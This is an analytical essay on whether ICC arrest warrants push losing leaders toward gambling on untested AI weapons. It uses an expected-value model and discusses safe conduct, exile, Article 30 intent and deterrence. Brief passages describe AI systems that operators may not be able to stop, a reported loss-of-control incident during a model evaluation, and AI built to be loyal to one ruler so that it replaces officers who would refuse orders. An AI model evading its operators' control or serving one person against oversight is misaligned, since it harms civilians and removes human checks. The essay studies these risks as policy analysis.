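People who organise peace talks have been asking for wanted leaders to be able to attend, which is a more modest request than a bargain over office. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Arrest Warrants by International Criminal Tribunals and Peace Negotiations* (2026), remarks for a meeting that March, proposed that the Court could suspend the execution of a warrant or recognise safe conduct for people whose presence is indispensable. This relief would cover only genuine peace talks, for a limited time and in a particular place, and the warrant would apply again afterwards. According to Maia, the ruling that June kept the decision with the Court but gave hosts no advance permission.

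Gaeta, a law professor who moderated a discussion at the same meeting, thinks the judges could already delay a request for arrest while talks are under way. She also argues that moving talks to a non-member state doesn't fully solve the problem, because a wanted person may have to pass through a member state to get there. In practice, leaders still manage to travel. In July 2026 Netanyahu flew over several member states on his way to Washington, according to Justice in Conflict's *Obligations, up in the Air?* (2026).

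Safe conduct would make it easier for a leader to attend talks, but would do little for one deciding whether to retire, because it changes neither the value of exile nor the risk of a later handover in the choice formula. A president could sign an agreement in Geneva and still have the same reasons for staying in office.

A charge can exclude a leader from peace talks without ending them if someone else can commit his side to a deal. Before the 1995 Dayton talks that ended the Bosnian war, the Yugoslavia tribunal had charged Karadžić and Mladić, who stayed away. Milošević, whom it had not yet charged, negotiated on the Bosnian Serbs' behalf. In *Peace vs. Justice*, Hazan, who advises a mediation organisation in Geneva, asked how the Dayton agreement could have ended the war without him. Hazan's other example, Putin, is weaker. *Peace vs. Justice*, written before Putin's warrant, warned that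 charging him could prevent any negotiation and escalate the war. The first warning was too strong, because Putin has since met Trump twice and sent delegations to talks with Ukraine.

Martin Griffiths, a former UN envoy to Yemen, was more cautious. In *Peace-Making in a Fractured World* (2025), he called balancing accountability against practical considerations a "classic and persistent dilemma". He had Sudan in mind, where many people oppose including the RSF in a settlement. He wants mediators to honour both demands, but does not explain what they should do when a commander will sign only if promised safety.

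Langer comes closest to an answer. He first said that quiet diplomacy could make room for negotiation and that justice could follow. When Baradhan pressed him about Gaza and Sudan, he conceded that this was too tidy, since formal justice has almost always needed a change of power first. He now advises mediators to stop the killing where they can, refuse blanket amnesties and protect the evidence for later. This is sensible advice, but a ruler who hears it knows that the mediators offering him a deal also intend to preserve the case against him.

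## What this implies for a losing leader tempted to gamble on AI

A leader who trusts no offer of safety may look for a way to win instead. He could give an untested or poorly controlled AI system command of weapons, cyberattacks or military strategy, hoping that it reverses a war he is losing. Nobody knows how often an untested system would do what its operators intend, and operators might not be able to stop a poorly controlled one.

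No published study appears to test whether the threat of prosecution makes losing leaders more likely to gamble on AI, and the technology is too new for there to be many cases. Any link is an inference from the choice formula, what wanted leaders have done so far, and research on AI in war.

### The gamble in numbers

The invented values used earlier were 100 for victory, 0 for defeat, 60 for safe exile and 10 for a cell in The Hague. If ordinary fighting gives a losing leader a 10 percent chance of victory and the AI system gives him a 30 percent chance, ordinary fighting is worth 10 and the AI gamble is worth 30. A leader with safe exile rejects both and leaves. If there is an 80 percent risk that the host hands him over to the court, exile is worth only 20. He still prefers exile to ordinary fighting, but he now takes the gamble.

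Without the AI system, this leader has a 10 percent chance of victory and would choose exile unless a handover were certain. The system raises his chance of victory enough that the risk of a handover can keep him fighting, and he gambles whenever that risk is above 60 percent.

| Leader with a 10 percent chance of winning | Value of leaving | Without the AI system | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe exile | 60 | leaves | leaves |
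| Has ordered killings, no warrant, 50 percent risk of a handover | 35 | leaves | leaves |
| The same leader after a warrant, 80 percent risk | 20 | leaves | gambles |
| Has ordered killings, no warrant, but already expects an 80 percent risk | 20 | leaves | gambles |
| Enemies would probably kill him abroad | 5 | fights | gambles |

A warrant changes the decision only for leaders in the second and third rows. If Krcmaric is right that culpable leaders distrust exile even before a court names them, many of them belong in the fourth row, where a warrant does not change the decision.

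The leader's calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. If the system had a 5 percent chance of causing a million deaths abroad, the expected toll would be 50,000 deaths, and the gamble would still be worth 30 to him. Failure would also leave him no worse off than an ordinary defeat, since he can lose his office and his life only once.

That last assumption is too simple for some leaders. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which models an AI race between states, treats conquest by a rival and catastrophe caused by AI as equally bad, but concedes that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. A ruler may feel the same about his country or his children. If the gamble carries a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe, he should refuse it if he thinks the catastrophe is at least as far below defeat as victory is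 above it. If he puts the chance at 2 percent, he should refuse only if the catastrophe is at least five times that far below defeat. Losing leaders have a strong motive to believe the lower figure, and with an untested system nobody can prove them wrong.

### Who could try it

Of the three leaders still in office under the Court's public warrants, two command armies that already use AI in combat. Russian forces use it to identify targets, pilot drones and support tactical decisions, and Israeli forces have used it to find Hamas leaders and command centres, according to the Hoover Institution. As far as is publicly known, these tools help soldiers with particular tasks, and no army has let one run a campaign. A white paper from Harvard's Belfer Center opens with Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but he was predicting a long contest between states, and his army has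 not been close to defeat in Ukraine. Netanyahu's trouble in December 2026 is a vote in parliament, which weapons cannot help him win.

The leaders nearest to defeat have tended to have the least access to advanced AI. Gaddafi's government could not have built a leading model in 2011, and the Taliban could not build one today. Buying one would also be hard. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has supplied them to American security agencies for planning and cyber operations. In a statement quoted by EurAsian Times, it also said that frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that it will not knowingly provide a product that puts American troops and civilians at risk.

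A company's refusal matters less once a capable model is free to download. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) lists such releases as one way smaller states and armed groups could get dangerous systems, though it does not forecast when. All its conclusions about smaller wars and loss of control over AI depend on that access. So few leaders can take the gamble now, but the number is likely to grow and include some with much weaker armies than Russia's.

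The system might not do as it was told. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it was working with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to deal with a security incident during a model evaluation, which Kempkey and colleagues cite as a recent case of loss of control. If one of the world's best-equipped developers can have such trouble during a test, an army in retreat would probably do worse.

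Poor reliability ought to deter a leader from gambling on an AI system. With exile worth 20, he needs better than a 20 percent chance of victory, so he would leave if he thought the system's faults cut his chances from 30 to 15 percent. But a system that its makers struggle to contain may also look powerful, and that might attract a desperate leader.

Officers could also refuse, as Bashir's generals did in 2019. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories, bridges and railways, and many officials and commanders, including armaments minister Albert Speer, avoided carrying it out. People who expect to survive a leader's fall have reasons to disobey him.

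AI may weaken this protection. In a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI systems able to replace soldiers and officials could remove that need. They worried most about systems built to be loyal to one person. They were writing about seizing power rather than losing a war, but a ruler holding out in his capital would want such systems too. For now, people still have to connect the system to the weapons, and how many it takes depends on the gamble. Handing an air force over to AI would involve hundreds of officers, while a cyberattack might need only a small unit, so it is the gamble a leader could most easily order against his generals' wishes.

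Prosecutors can affect whether officers desert their president too, because officers who face warrants of their own gain less by deserting. In Russia, the Court has also issued warrants for Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, and Sergei Shoigu, the former defence minister. This makes warrants for the people around a leader a concern, as well as warrants for the leader, though many Russian officers who could block an order face no public warrant.

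### Whether reckless use of AI is a crime

The ICC prosecutor's office published its policy on cyber-enabled crimes on 3 December 2025. According to GMA News' *ICC prosecutor launches policy on probing cyber crimes*, the office will treat such cases "on an equal basis with other types of criminality" and is prepared to prosecute both those who commit the crimes and those who facilitate them. The policy does not expand the Court's jurisdiction, and no ICC case focused on cyber-enabled crimes is publicly known, according to Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes*.

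A leader who deliberately uses AI to hunt down civilians is as guilty as one who uses rifles. Guilt is harder to judge when a leader switches on a system he does not understand and hopes for the best.

The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute*, released for consultation in March 2025, acknowledged in one paragraph that autonomous tools may have effects that neither their designers nor their users intended or foresaw. The office would apply the same principles as in any other case, including the requirement of a guilty mind. In the ICCBA's *Position Paper*, the AI working group of the Court's bar association asked for further guidance on foreseeability and on how to attribute the acts of opaque systems. The final policy recognises the need to understand how autonomous systems affect responsibility, according to ASIL, which suggests that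 the office has not settled the question.

The obstacle to convicting such a leader is proving a guilty mind. Unless the Rome Statute provides otherwise, Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, which the Court's appeals judges have read as requiring virtual certainty. A leader who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that an AI system will bomb a hospital is well short of virtual certainty.

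Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem (2026), in *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes*, describe a similar case in which an operator has little time to approve a list of military networks from an AI program and cannot check how the program chose them. If the system then attacks a civilian network, the operator is unlikely to be guilty of directing an attack against civilian objects. They add that only natural persons can commit crimes under the Statute, so the Court could not try the system.

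Prosecutors could also try Article 28, under which a military commander answers for subordinates' crimes if he knew or "should have known" about them. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats this argument as open but hard to win, because a system acting at machine speed may give a commander no warning before the harm. Article 28 also requires a crime by a subordinate, and if a machine cannot commit one, the commander may have no crime to answer for.

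The second route looks better. Under the draft policy, an indiscriminate attack could count as an intentional attack on civilians, for example the deliberate release of a destructive computer worm that spreads through all kinds of systems. A leader who told an AI system to disable whatever it could reach in the enemy's country would be close to that example. Such attacks can spread widely. The 2017 NotPetya malware seems to have been aimed at Ukrainian banks, airports and energy companies, but it hit more than 2,300 organisations in over 100 countries.

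The leader's defence also weakens over time. He may be able to say that he did not foresee the first massacre, but once reports of it reach him and he leaves the system running, he knows what it does. Wilmshurst and colleagues note that under customary international law, recklessness is enough for the war crime of attacking civilians, so a national court applying that standard could convict him for the first massacre even if the ICC could not.

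### Whether deterrence offsets the effect

The law could deter leaders whom no court wants yet. Suppose such a leader values staying in power at 100 and can escape to an exile he values at 60 if he falls. With a 50 percent chance of staying, his prospects are worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80. Using an untested AI system would raise that chance to 70 percent but kill many civilians. If he expects a charge that cuts the value of exile to 20, using the system is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, so he does not use it. If he expects to escape a charge because he never intended the deaths, using it is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88, so he uses it.

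For a leader already under a warrant, exile is worth 20 whatever he does. His prospects are worth 60 without the system and 76 with it, so he uses it even if the law is perfectly clear. Closing the gap in Article 30 would therefore help with the first leader and do almost nothing about the second. (It would also make the first leader easier to turn into the second.)

A clearer rule may not deter leaders much. Jo and Simmons found that the Court restrains some governments, but they studied the killing of civilians by soldiers and rebels, where it is usually possible to find out who gave the orders. Cyber operations are covert, the evidence may lie in several countries, and attacks are hard to trace to a person, as Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* explains. Legal scholars made similar points about the draft policy in a symposium introduced by the NUS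 Centre for International Law in Singapore. A leader who is losing a war may also give little weight to a trial ten years away.

AI suppliers are probably easier to deter than rulers because they have much more to lose. *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, examines whether providers of AI targeting systems could be liable for war crimes. The Rome Statute sets a high bar, since a person who assists a crime must act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and a company that merely sells to a reckless government may not meet that standard. But an executive who wants to keep travelling has reason to avoid sales that might create liability.

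### The warrant beside other causes of desperation

Leaders have gambled on new weapons in losing wars even when they had no international court to fear. In January 1917 Germany's leaders decided to let submarines sink merchant ships without warning, expecting Britain to give in before American troops could arrive in strength. The United States entered the war in April, and Germany lost. Its leaders had feared defeat and what might happen to them at home, which is roughly Goemans's explanation for their conduct.

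War shortens testing even when the leader has no personal reason to be reckless. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* reports that AI has moved from the laboratory to combat in months rather than years, and gives Ukraine's use of AI-assisted drones in Operation Spider's Web as an example. Volodymyr Zelensky is not under an ICC warrant, but his country had reason enough to hurry because it was under attack and short of soldiers.

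Kempkey and colleagues argue more generally that time pressure, scarce resources and a belief that the first side to deploy will win could lead governments in smaller wars to field AI systems before making them safe, and to give them more information and authority than they should have. They call this the most speculative of their three hypotheses. They also suggest that leaders at war may instead become more cautious about unpredictable systems, because a failure could be devastating. Such caution is plausible for a government with a reasonable chance of winning, but least plausible for the leader in the table, who will probably lose anyway.

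The cases of wanted leaders so far give little support to the idea that a warrant would decide whether a losing leader gambles on AI. Of the five who were in office when the Court announced their warrants, only Gaddafi was losing a war badly enough to have considered such a gamble. If he put exile at 30 and defeat at 25, as his words and conduct suggest, ordinary fighting with a 10 percent chance of victory was worth 32.5 to him, and a gamble with a 30 percent chance would have been worth 47.5. He would have gambled even with a guaranteed host and no warrant. Milošević, who was charged while NATO was bombing his country, accepted a settlement.

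A Russian collapse is the case to worry about. Putin has the means to gamble on AI, and on the earlier figures fear of The Hague could more than double his expected loss from a humiliating peace, unless his successors would probably imprison or kill him anyway. His nuclear weapons already give him a far more terrible long shot, but an AI-directed cyberattack might tempt him because it looks less drastic and he could deny ordering it.

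Several measures would reduce the danger without changing the warrants, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes two. It calls for states to keep AI that could be used as a weapon away from rogue actors. It also argues that a state making an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or by bombing its data centres. A threat of punishment means little to a ruler who expects to lose everything, but sabotage does not depend on frightening him because it makes the system less likely to work. However, rivals have to notice the project in time, and a downloaded model running on a few ordinary servers would be hard to detect and offer few targets.

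In the table, removing the warrant changes the choice of one of the three leaders who gamble. Denying them the AI system changes the choice of all three, although the last keeps fighting by ordinary means.
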